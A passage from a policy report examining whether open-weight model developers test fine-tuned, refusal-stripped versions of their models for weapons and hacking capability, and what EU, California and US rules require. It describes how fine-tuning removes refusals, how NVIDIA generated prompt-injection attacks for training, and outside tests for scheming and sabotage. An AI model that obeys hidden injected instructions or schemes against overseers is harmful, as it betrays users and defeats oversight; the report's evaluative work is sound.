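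The public numbers cover only a safeguard that Thinking Machines itself does not expect to last, not what the models can do once it is gone. Developers have good reason to keep detailed answers about weapons private, but an attacker can learn very little from a total score, and OpenAI published such totals for gpt-oss.

The company's statement that removing refusals "did not reveal substantially greater capability" is hard to interpret without scores. Inkling may lack the dangerous knowledge, which would be reassuring. But the test questions may have been harmless stand-ins that the released model already answered, as most of OpenAI's biology questions were. In that case, removing refusals would change little, whatever the model knew. Or the altered versions may still have refused some requests. Refusal rates like those METR requested from OpenAI would help here too.

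Access to tools can also affect test results. A browser raised gpt-oss's biology scores. According to its model card, Inkling scores 29.7 per cent without tools and 46.0 per cent with them on the text-only version of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. Thinking Machines does not say which tools the helpful-only versions had.

### A model made to be fine-tuned

OpenAI needed to estimate how dangerous gpt-oss could become in absolute terms, because it had to compare the model with its High threshold. Thinking Machines mainly wanted to know whether releasing Inkling would add to the risk from models people could already download. Leaving out the biology and hacking training may seem less important for that comparison, because training that improved Inkling and its rivals equally would not change the difference between them.

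The comparison with rivals may even have been fairer than OpenAI's, in which gpt-oss got extra training that the other models did not. Its fairness depends on how Thinking Machines dealt with the rivals' own refusals, which the company does not explain. If it left those refusals in place, the rivals would have looked less capable than they are, and Inkling's added risk would have looked larger than it is.

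Still, Inkling might improve more than its rivals from the same training, because Thinking Machines built it to be a good model to fine-tune and advertises it as one. For example, Inkling and a rival might both score 50 on a hazard test once they stop refusing, and the same biology training might then take Inkling to 65 and the rival to 55. Releasing Inkling would then add ten points to what an attacker could reach, but comparing the helpful-only versions would show no difference. These numbers are invented, and Inkling may respond to such training no better than other models do, but the company's reported test doesn't measure that response.

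OpenAI's result for gpt-oss doesn't settle the question, because Kaunismaa and colleagues got much larger gains by further training a Llama model. In the model card, Thinking Machines writes only that its data processing may include filtering for safety, so readers can't tell whether the company removed hazardous biology data. If it did, further training could restore knowledge that a helpful-only version lacks.

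The company treats this as an open research problem. In August 2026, in *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, it offered outside researchers up to $50,000 each in Tinker credits and listed worst-case and marginal risk among the topics it wanted to fund. One of its questions is how quickly safeguards break down as an attacker puts in more time, data or effort, which OpenAI's experiments did not measure either. Each grant is at most a twentieth of the computing budget OpenAI assumed, though Wei and colleagues needed far less to make a model better at hacking.

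### What the decision rested on

Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open models posed. It has not published an absolute threshold like OpenAI's High, or said how large a difference would count as material. Under this rule, a company could release a model that gives a novice real help with a pathogen if other downloadable models give the same help. Small increases in risk could also accumulate over a series of such releases.

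Thinking Machines calls a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability "important but not sufficient". It says it also considered whether Inkling could make existing capabilities meaningfully easier to use through its ability to handle images and audio, its ease of customisation, or its accessibility.

The ability to process images could well matter to a novice, since most participants with language models in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues uploaded images. But earlier open models already had this ability. Inkling's model card includes image-test scores for two of them, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and both did slightly better than Inkling on a broad test of questions with pictures.

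Inkling is also harder to run than gpt-oss, which fits on one graphics card. Even in compressed form, it needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, or eight of NVIDIA's H200 chips. Inkling-Small needs 180 gigabytes, which two H200s can supply. It beats the larger model on some tests, scoring 89.5 per cent against 87.2 on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. But it does worse at recalling facts, scoring 20.6 per cent against Inkling's 43.9 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions. An attacker might therefore prefer the smaller model for planning and the larger one for obscure details, though a web search could make up some of the difference.

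These comparisons make the company's conclusion plausible. Many open models were already at least as capable as Inkling in general, so it would be a little surprising if Inkling stood out only in weapons and hacking. But Thinking Machines has given outsiders much less help in checking its conclusion than OpenAI did.

### The outside testers

Thinking Machines gave four organisations early access to Inkling. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. The other two studied dangers closer to those in OpenAI's framework. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tried to elicit dangerous CBRN and hacking capabilities. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, tested for loss of control, including scheming (when a model secretly pursues its own goal), sabotage, and whether the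 model could detect it was being evaluated.

FAR.AI's work is most relevant to the fine-tuning result, but the public account of it is brief. Thinking Machines summarises all four organisations' findings together. The testers did not identify capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open models or, "where relevant", did not find Inkling's safeguards meaningfully weaker. The company does not say which finding applies to which tester. This matters for an open release because a finding about safeguards stops being useful when someone removes them.

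It also does not say whether FAR.AI or Apollo received the helpful-only versions. If FAR.AI had only the released model, it would have had to get around the refusals with prompts, and a failure to obtain dangerous help would be weaker evidence. If it had a helpful-only version, its result would be an independent check on the company's own, like the one SecureBio provided for gpt-oss. Thinking Machines does not mention any outside review of its fine-tuning method like the one METR did for OpenAI.

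For loss of control, the company instead compared Inkling with public frontier models and found it "materially below frontier capabilities". This finding supports release more strongly than a tie with other open models would, because it doesn't depend on what people can already download. But the model cards mention refusal-suppressed versions only for CBRN and cyber. Someone who retrains Inkling could also change how it behaves when it works unsupervised, and a test of the released version would not show this.

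### Opening access in stages

Thinking Machines argues more broadly that the safety of a release depends on the world it enters as well as on the model. It regards safe open models as public goods, because they let people inspect and revise choices that would otherwise rest with a few companies, but it says that releasing weights indiscriminately is unsafe. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Defenders could use such a model to repair their systems, but attackers could use it against any systems not yet repaired.

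The company proposes to widen access gradually. Selected defenders would get the hosted model early, as they did with Mythos Preview, so they could find and fix weaknesses. Vetted defenders could fine-tune it to detect attacks, and vetted safety researchers could study its internals. The public would then have monitored access before anyone could download the weights. At each step, the company would choose the most open option the evidence supports, and it says the sequence need not end in an open release.

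Hosted fine-tuning is central to this plan. On Tinker, users supply their own data and training methods, while the weights stay on the company's computers. Thinking Machines accepts that this allows more misuse than ordinary hosted access, but it can still monitor customers and revoke their access, which it couldn't do if they downloaded the weights. The company sells this service, so it has a commercial reason to recommend it as a stage, but the argument is sound regardless.

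A period of hosted fine-tuning could also improve a worst-case estimate, because the developer would see how much the model gains from many kinds of training that its own staff had not tried. It would be less informative about determined attackers, who have good reason to wait if they expect the weights to become public soon, since they could then do the dangerous training unobserved.

Thinking Machines released the weights of both first-generation models at their full launch. It staged the release of their successor, as PyTorchKR's *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저* (2026) points out. On 5 November 2026, *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* announced the launch of the 594-billion-parameter model on Tinker, without open weights. The company planned to release the weights the following week, after outside safety testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make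 a model misbehave).

A week gives defenders little time to learn from a model and its developer little time to notice patterns of misuse. Inkling 2 Small was also far more capable than the models the company had tested in the summer, so those fine-tuning results are weak evidence about it. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) puts it 18 points above Inkling-Small on a general index, and calculates that releasing the weights would make it the highest-scoring open model from outside China. The company might reply that the new model was still behind the best hosted models and that slow release stages would leave defenders studying outdated ones. A comparison with existing open models could also favour release, since DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored slightly higher on the same index.

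### The promised stop conditions

Thinking Machines calls its post "a high-level framework, not a complete release standard". It has promised a more detailed framework that will cover evaluations, access criteria and stop conditions (findings that would halt a move towards open weights). It gave no date and has not yet committed to any particular stop condition. It also left questions open, including what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how to allow for uncertainty, and what change in a model's capability or accessibility should cause a pause.

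The company does not appear to have published that framework by early December 2026, although it has continued to release models. One is a 26-billion-parameter model for personal computers, which Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, presented on 20 November in *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (merve, 2026). OpenAI kept its exact test thresholds private but published a definition of High before it tested gpt-oss. Thinking Machines has not yet published an equivalent, so outsiders can't tell what result would have kept Inkling's weights closed.

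## What NVIDIA, Google and Meta report about their open models

NVIDIA, Google and Meta have each published large families of open models. The main documents that came with Nemotron 3 Ultra, Gemma 4 and Llama 4 describe neither worst-case training like that OpenAI reported for gpt-oss nor a smaller test like the one Thinking Machines reported for Inkling.

The three companies may have run worst-case fine-tuning tests without reporting them, since developers keep some safety work private. Casper and colleagues give the same warning about the ten model families they reviewed. Outsiders can compare only what each company reported doing, what it promised and what it left out. The table covers NVIDIA's technical report and main model card, the safety section of Google's model card, Meta's model card, and each company's policy on severe risks.

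| | NVIDIA: Nemotron 3 Ultra | Google: Gemma 4 | Meta: Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a version without refusals | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Trained a version for dangerous skill | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Published scores for dangerous capabilities | None | None | None, only written conclusions |
| Policy on testing altered models | Promises stress tests of frontier models, with no mention of altered versions | Promises tests with supporting software added | Promises tests that allow for tools an attacker might add |

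### Nemotron 3 Ultra

NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra on 4 June 2026. It has 550 billion parameters, nearly five times as many as the larger gpt-oss model. NVIDIA's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), describes the model's training in great detail, including two pieces of safety work.

The first was ordinary safety training. NVIDIA started with about 45,000 English examples of how to respond to sensitive requests, translated them into six languages, and discarded translations whose meaning had changed. That left about 135,000 examples.

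The second was training against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task. For example, a support ticket might contain a hidden instruction to change a customer's records. NVIDIA had one Nemotron model rewrite such instructions until a smaller one followed them, and kept only the successful attacks.

Both kinds of training help people who use the model as NVIDIA released it. But training against prompt injection is meant to protect an honest user from malicious instructions in a document, and in a worst-case test the user is the attacker. NVIDIA reports about 30 test results for the finished model, and none measures refusals, CBRN knowledge or hacking.

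In the model card, NVIDIA (2026) advises users not to get around the model's safeguards "without a substantially similar guardrail", and leaves developers to deal with unforeseen misuse. This is sensible advice for a business building a product, but it won't stop an attacker. The card refers readers to separate subcards for more on safety. One of these, *Safety and Security* for the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano, describes how NVIDIA used another model to exclude potentially harmful material from the training data. If NVIDIA did the same for Ultra, the model may have learned less that is dangerous, but only a test could show how much less.

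### What else NVIDIA gave away

An attacker may not need to remove Ultra's refusals, because NVIDIA also published the base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful ones. The base model is much less capable. It scored 50.0 on GPQA's science questions, compared with 87.0 for the finished model, although NVIDIA ran the two tests differently.

NVIDIA also published its training recipe, much of the data, and the simulated tasks it used for reinforcement learning. The safety examples make up a little over 1 per cent of the post-training examples listed in the model card, so someone repeating the process could leave them out. Retraining a model this size would be very expensive, though, and fine-tuning the finished model to stop refusing would be far easier.

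The published material probably matters more for raising the model's skill. OpenAI assumed that its attacker already had strong infrastructure for RL, and NVIDIA provides free software for that kind of training. Anyone who wanted to run an independent worst-case test could also start from NVIDIA's own methods.

NVIDIA's training also gives some idea of how much better Ultra could become. The company trained more than ten specialist versions, then had the main model learn from them. For one specialist, in mathematics, science and other academic subjects, NVIDIA started with a nearly finished Ultra and trained it mostly on worked solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from China. The specialist's score on Humanity's Last Exam, without tools, rose from 25.6 to 32.1. The released Ultra scored 26.7.

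NVIDIA therefore had a version that was clearly better at hard academic questions than the one it published. The 6.5-point gain is larger than any OpenAI got from its biology training on gpt-oss. The comparison is loose, because the tests were different and NVIDIA used 40 billion tokens of training text, but it is still a reason not to assume that Ultra would respond to dangerous training as weakly as gpt-oss did.

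### How NVIDIA assigns risk levels

NVIDIA's policy on severe risks took effect in August 2025, the month gpt-oss came out. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA gives each product a model risk (MR) level from 1 to 5. The company scores the product's intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest score sets the level.

| Level | Intended use, for example | Capabilities, for example | Autonomy | Oversight |
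|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail, or no intended industry | Object detection | Answers requests | Engineers document test results |
| MR2 | Financial services | Text generation | Deterministic agent | Engineers document test results |
| MR3 | Healthcare | Molecule discovery | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers also document safeguards, with periodic reviews |
| MR4 | Defence | Many distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Detailed assessment, which a business unit leader approves |
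| MR5 | None listed | Many undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent that needs no user approval | Detailed assessment, which an independent committee approves |

For instance, a model that detects products on a shop's shelves would normally be rated MR1, but it would be rated MR5 if it acted without anyone's approval.

All three criteria describe the product as NVIDIA designs it, not what users might change. People who download a model decide what to use it for and how much freedom to give it, and they can retrain it to do new things. A general-purpose model designed for no particular industry gets the lowest score for intended use, so its capabilities would have to raise its level.

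Ultra's level is unclear because neither the technical report nor the main model card gives it, although Simkin and colleagues write that NVIDIA stores relevant data from its risk evaluations in model cards. They also write that NVIDIA is not developing any frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models more capable than the most advanced existing models. NVIDIA calls Ultra "frontier-scale" in the model card, but Ultra trails other open models on most of the company's own tests, so it wouldn't meet that definition. It could still be MR5 if NVIDIA considers its capabilities undefined.

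The definition of a frontier model also changes as the best models improve. A model could be more dangerous than any that existed a year earlier and still not count as frontier if a competitor had a stronger one. OpenAI's High threshold for biology doesn't have this weakness because its baseline is fixed.

NVIDIA can lower a product from MR5 to MR4 by testing it in a well-defined setting and then using technical means to restrict it to that setting. The company can't rely on this for an open model, because users can remove the restriction.

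### Scoring individual hazards

In the detailed assessment, NVIDIA's staff score each hazard with a formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4 and the other four factors from 0.5 to 2, with higher numbers for worse hazards. The total ranges from 1 to 64.

No factor in the formula measures how many people a hazard would harm. Rare catastrophes are the main reason to make a worst-case estimate, but the formula can score them no higher than a common nuisance. For example, if a model could help someone cause a disaster that was very unlikely but permanent, sudden, hard to foresee and hidden until too late, the hazard would score 1 × 4 × 4, or 16. A frequent fault with the middle score on everything else would also score 16 (4 × 2 × 2).

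The method also depends on safeguards that an open model's users can remove. In one example, Simkin and colleagues lower a model's risk score for spreading disinformation from 49 to 5 by blocking toxic prompts, limiting how quickly users can send requests, and adding a hidden watermark to the output. Someone running the model on their own machine could remove all three, and the score for that person's use would still be 49. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that a company has fewer ways to reduce risk once people can download a model, but they give no separate method for scoring such models.

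NVIDIA recognises the danger that OpenAI tested for, which is that users could train a model on dangerous tasks or make it refuse less. In its policy, NVIDIA promises to limit these uses by restricting the fine-tuning of frontier models in NeMo Customizer, its software for adapting models. This could work for people using NeMo Customizer, but anyone with the weights can use different software. Other measures in the policy, such as returning to an earlier version or withdrawing a model from the market, also do little about copies that people already have.

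In its policy, NVIDIA promises to stress-test frontier models against extreme but plausible scenarios, and it lists CBRN weapons and cyberattacks among the hazards. Its methods include sets of questions about hazardous knowledge, experts who try to provoke harmful output, and Garak, a program that automatically tries many known attacks. NVIDIA treats Garak as a top priority before releasing a model. These methods can find weaknesses in the version the company plans to release, but Simkin and colleagues don't mention retraining a model to see what else it could do.

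### What "the same rigorous" evaluations cover

Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026. Its models range from ones small enough for a phone to one with 31 billion parameters, and Google published both base and finished versions. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, writes in the model card that Gemma 4 undergoes "the same rigorous safety evaluations" as Gemini, Google's hosted models.

The card lists the kinds of content these evaluations are meant to prevent: child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit material, hate speech and harassment. Google reports few violations and major improvements over earlier Gemma models, but gives no numbers. Instructions for making a weapon would presumably count as dangerous content, so the tests may have included some CBRN questions. But a low violation rate, like a high refusal rate, doesn't measure the model's knowledge.

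Google also writes that it did all the testing "without safety filters". These filters are usually separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Turning them off is the right choice for an open model, since users may not run them, but it doesn't remove the model's own refusal training.

Google also tests Gemini for severe risks, including CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, under its Frontier Safety Framework. If "the same" evaluations include those tests, Google tested Gemma 4 for more risks than the card's safety section shows. If the phrase refers only to content policies, the promise is much narrower.

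Even the full Gemini process might not be enough for Gemma, because Google keeps control of Gemini after release but not of downloaded copies of Gemma. Giving both models the same test would leave out the main difference in their risks.

Google's framework, updated in September 2025, defines critical capability levels at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra protection. The protection it recommends includes securing the weights against theft, because someone who obtains them can remove most safeguards. Google could hardly publish the weights of a model at one of these levels without giving up that protection.

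Google says it tries to test whether a model has reached such a level by adding suitable supporting software and other enhancements, so that the results reflect what people are likely to build with it. A worst-case estimate has a similar aim. But supporting software doesn't change the weights, so a developer could test with a lot of it and still learn little about what the model would do after fine-tuning.

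### Whether smaller models need less testing

In its March 2025 technical report on Gemma 3, Google acknowledged that releasing weights is irreversible but argued that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model often gives enough assurance about a less capable one. It therefore ran a shorter set of tests on Gemma 3, including multiple-choice questions about CBRN topics, and concluded that the model's knowledge of those topics was low.

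This is a reasonable argument. If careful testers can't get dangerous help from Gemini, a much weaker model from the same company probably can't provide it either, even after someone retrains it. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it compared gpt-oss with o3. Google can also concentrate its specialists on the models most likely to cause trouble.

The argument that a Gemma model is safe because it is weaker than Google's best Gemini model works only if the Gemini model is safely below the danger level. In August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning threshold for CBRN risks. After that, Google would also have to show that the Gemma model was weaker by a margin wide enough to allow for whatever an attacker could add.

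The number of parameters is a poor guide to that margin. The largest Gemma 4 model scored 84.3 per cent on GPQA, close to the 87.0 per cent that NVIDIA reports for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has about 18 times as many parameters. Gemma 3's 27-billion-parameter model scored only 42.4 per cent, without the step-by-step reasoning that Gemma 4 used. A rule exempting every model below 40 billion parameters would have exempted both Gemma models, although the newer one answered about twice as many questions correctly.

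Small models seem to store fewer obscure facts. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 19.5 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, while the 12-billion-parameter version scored only 5.2 per cent, although it scored 78.8 per cent on GPQA. With web search, the larger model's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose to 26.5 per cent, about the same as Ultra's without tools. An attacker could also use web search to make up for some of a small model's missing knowledge.

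A small model also costs less to retrain, so more attackers can do it, including people who could never afford to run Ultra. A worst-case test is cheaper for Google for the same reason. The company could remove the refusals from a 31-billion-parameter model with a tiny fraction of the computing budget OpenAI assumed. The low cost doesn't prove that the test is worth doing, but it weakens the case for skipping it because the model is small.

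### Meta's framework and Llama 4

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) came closer than NVIDIA's policy to asking for a worst-case estimate. It described ways someone might use AI to cause a catastrophe through hacking, chemical weapons or biological weapons, and then set three levels of risk. Meta would stop developing a model at the highest level, keep one at the middle level inside the company until it had reduced the risk, and release one at the lowest level.

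A model reached the highest level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of these scenarios. It reached the middle level if it gave significant uplift but not enough for the whole task. The word "uniquely" makes the highest level depend on marginal risk, since a model is unlikely to reach it if people can already get the same help elsewhere.

Meta also wrote that it would prepare the version it tested to account for tools and supporting software an attacker might add. It would consider what the attacker could afford and whether they could get materials or a laboratory. These are the right things to consider for an open model. An evaluator could read them as including fine-tuning, but Meta didn't commit to removing refusals or to training a model in a dangerous field.

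Llama 4 came out two months later, in April 2025. In the model card, Meta reported using expert-designed tests to assess whether the models could help people plan or carry out chemical and biological attacks. It also tested their ability to automate cyberattacks and exploit software flaws, and concluded that they did not plausibly enable catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity. Meta gave no scores for these tests and did not mention testing an altered version of the models.

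Meta had published more about Llama 3, whose report described uplift studies with human participants. Outside researchers have since run parts of the missing fine-tuning test on those older models. Dombrowski and colleagues removed the safeguards, and Kaunismaa and colleagues trained a Llama model in harmful chemistry. Both results came after Meta had released the weights, so they could inform only later decisions.

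### xAI and the Allen Institute for AI

Neither xAI nor the Allen Institute for AI appears to have reported a worst-case fine-tuning test. xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025. One condition for deployment in its risk management framework from the same month is that a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. An attacker could retrain the downloaded model so that it no longer meets this condition. The Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation, publishes the training data and code for its Olmo models along with the weights. Its reported safety results mostly concern whether its models refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

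### The case against worst-case tests

No American developer of open models appears to have argued publicly against worst-case fine-tuning tests as such. Google comes closest in its reasoning about Gemma 3, but it argues for testing weaker models less. Most developers seem to have skipped the tests without rejecting them, though they could still make serious arguments against them.

One objection to requiring worst-case fine-tuning tests is their cost. Universities and small non-profits don't have computing budgets, private data or RL systems comparable to OpenAI's. If every open release needed such a test, only the richest companies could publish models, and open models are supposed to limit those companies' dominance. The test also creates a dangerous model that the developer has to keep secure.

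This argument is strong for the Allen Institute but weak for NVIDIA. NVIDIA was already training more than ten specialist versions of Ultra, so one more for biology or hacking would have taken fairly little extra computing. Finding suitable data and experts would be harder, but a company of NVIDIA's size can pay for them. Smaller developers could at least remove their models' refusals and run existing tests. Wei and colleagues found cheap ways to improve a model's hacking, which suggests that a useful test need not be as large as OpenAI's. The altered version could leak, but the developer can delete it after testing. If a leak would be too dangerous to risk, that is a strong reason not to publish the original weights.

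The argument from existing models seems more persuasive. According to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the most capable open models for building agents have lately come from China. NVIDIA's results support this. In its main comparison of seven open models, Ultra came first only at avoiding made-up answers and at finding information in very long texts. An attacker looking for the strongest model would probably choose another one.

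Even Ultra's lead in avoiding made-up answers may not help an attacker much. It could matter to a novice who can't spot mistakes, like the participants in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues who received wrong DNA sequences. On the test that NVIDIA used, Ultra answered 24.1 per cent of the questions correctly and declined to guess on 78.7 per cent of the rest, so it gave about 40 answers per 100 questions, of which about 60 per cent were right. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, gave about 57 answers per 100 questions, and about 63 per cent of those were right, so a novice would have done slightly better with Kimi.

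But these tests measure general ability, and a model can rank differently in a dangerous field. The fine-tuned gpt-oss, for example, had an unexpectedly clear lead over its open rivals on TroubleshootingBench. NVIDIA would have had to test Ultra to find out whether it had a similar strength.

Nobody has published a good measurement of the risk that existing open models already pose. Few developers report tests of altered models, and Reflection AI's comparison of open models shows only how they perform as released. When a developer notes that a stronger open model is already available, that model's worst case is therefore usually unknown too. If the stronger model is hard to retrain, or has had its hazardous knowledge filtered out, a weaker one could still add new risk.

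Finally, a developer could argue that delays and extra requirements reduce the benefits of openness. Researchers can study Ultra's weights, data and training methods in ways that no hosted model allows. In its article, DeepLearning.AI also argues that strong open models keep AI from being concentrated in a few companies, though it notes that NVIDIA profits when more developers build on models suited to its chips. If a test takes months, people may build on a competitor's model instead, perhaps one whose developer did even less testing.

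These are good reasons to publish models, and they may justify accepting some risk, but they don't justify leaving that risk unmeasured. OpenAI ran its test and still released gpt-oss. A company that releases its data, training software and base model, as NVIDIA does, has more to learn from such a test because attackers have more to work with.

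## Whether any rule requires a worst-case estimate

OpenAI chose to run its test on gpt-oss, and no law or official code in force in December 2026 appears to explicitly require other developers to do the same. The European Union's rules come closest. They probably require the developer of a very large open model to test a version without refusals, but they don't clearly require training that version in biology or hacking. California requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety policies, while the US federal government seems to rely on voluntary testing.

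### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, with heavier duties for models with systemic risk, a legal category meant for the most advanced ones. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet these heavier duties. The experts who led the drafting call the Code "a voluntary tool" in a statement on a Future of Life Institute website. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in another way. The European Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta, NVIDIA and Thinking Machines are not on the list.

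For risk assessment, the Code's glossary generally extends the word "model" to the most advanced versions with "limited or no safety and/or security mitigations", such as a helpful-only version. A signatory therefore can't easily claim that the word covers only the version it releases.

The rule on safeguards leads to the same conclusion. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the Code lists fine-tuning attacks as one example. How robust they need to be depends partly on how the developer plans to release the model. Refusals that an attacker can remove with fewer than 100 training examples are hardly robust, so the developer of an open model would have to show that the risk is acceptable without them. Casper and colleagues go further, arguing that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can only make an attack more expensive. Whether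 a safeguard is "sufficiently" robust then depends on how much the attacker can spend.

Under the Code, evaluators should also match the level of elicitation that attackers in a given scenario could achieve. The developer's report to the EU's AI Office must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk "with the model fully elicited". A developer that tested only the released version of a covered model would have trouble making that comparison.

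It is less clear whether the developer must also try to make the model more skilled. If the scenario involves a team with its own reinforcement learning system, the developer would need to do something like OpenAI's biology and hacking runs to match that team. If it involves a lone novice, removing the refusals and writing good prompts might be enough. The developer writes the scenarios, so it has a good deal of control over how hard the test will be.

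The drafters could have been more specific about people who download a model and retrain it. The chapter gives no budget for them, but the rules on protecting weights from theft describe one group of attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. That amount is close to the seven-figure computing budget OpenAI assumed.

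Signatories to the Code can skip some duties, including publishing a summary of their report, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on quick benchmarks, and must not differ in any way that would foreseeably raise the risk. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it applied the gpt-oss results to gpt-oss-safeguard. Google would find it harder to use a hosted Gemini model as the reference for an open Gemma model, because the Code lists release strategy and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among possible sources of risk.

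The exemption has a gap, though, because nobody needs to have tested the reference model after fine-tuning. A model can qualify partly because it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

### Would the Code have covered gpt-oss?

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply. That extension does not cover gpt-oss, but the heavier duties may not apply to it either.

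As adopted, the AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was probably below that threshold. OpenAI reported that training took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, or about 7.6 billion seconds. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the maximum at that precision is about 7.6 × 10^24 operations. Lower precision can double that maximum, but training runs usually reach less than half of a chip's maximum speed. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

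A limit based on training compute is easy to check before anyone runs a test, but it has the same weakness as a limit based on the number of parameters. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a model just under the limit can be more dangerous each year.

### California's SB 53

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), lists the law's main duties as publishing safety frameworks and transparency reports, sharing assessments of catastrophic risk, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, a large developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models.

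The law lets developers choose their tests, and its framework requirement does not mention model versions that others have altered. A developer could comply by testing only the version it releases, as long as its published framework describes that approach and the developer follows it.

SB 53 can still turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for tests that include fine-tuning if the company plans to release a model's weights. If OpenAI released a large enough open model under that framework, skipping the fine-tuning could violate California law as well as its own policy. But the law may also encourage companies to keep their promises vague, especially about expensive tests, because a developer that promises less has fewer obligations.

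Few open models are likely to fall under these rules. The revenue threshold for a large developer is $500 million a year, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold and far more than gpt-oss could have needed. The summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments that developers send to the state cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, not from public release.

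California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to explain how their tests assessed the risks of changes made after training. A company could hardly have complied by looking only at the released version, although the bill did not fully specify a worst-case test. In a committee analysis, the California Assembly calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch".

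### US federal arrangements

No federal statute or regulation in force in December 2026 appears to require a developer to test an open model, in either its original or an altered form, before releasing it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests. The order covered models with dangerous capabilities even if they had safeguards meant to keep users from accessing those capabilities. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

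The federal government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, the national standards agency. Developers cooperate with CAISI voluntarily, and anyone can test an open model after its release without the developer's help. CAISI has evaluated DeepSeek's models, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026), by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, cites those evaluations as evidence that Chinese models are much easier to jailbreak than American ones.

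That finding matters to a business choosing a model for its customers, but much less for a worst-case estimate, because fine-tuning can remove refusals from either country's models.

### A safe harbour in return for open releases

Competing companies that work together can break antitrust law, so the leading American AI laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection, to cooperate against security threats. These threats include theft of their models and distillation, in which a smaller model learns to copy a stronger one. Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose that laboratories claiming the protection should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, "once those models pass independent risk evaluations".

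The Manhattan Institute's summary of the proposal does not define those evaluations, name who would carry them out or mention altered models. Under the summary's wording, a test of the released version could meet the condition. The requirement to "pass" is still stronger than SB 53 in one respect, because a model that failed could not be released on schedule.

The definition would matter more here than for most voluntary releases. The leading laboratories generally keep their strongest models closed, and the proposal would push them to publish models they might otherwise have withheld. If those models were better than anything people could already download, the laboratories could not rely on the argument that a release adds little marginal risk. A fixed schedule would also put pressure on the evaluator. The laboratory would want to keep its antitrust protection and the public would be expecting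 the model, so an evaluator who asked for another two months of fine-tuning would be unpopular with both.

### DeepSeek's policy

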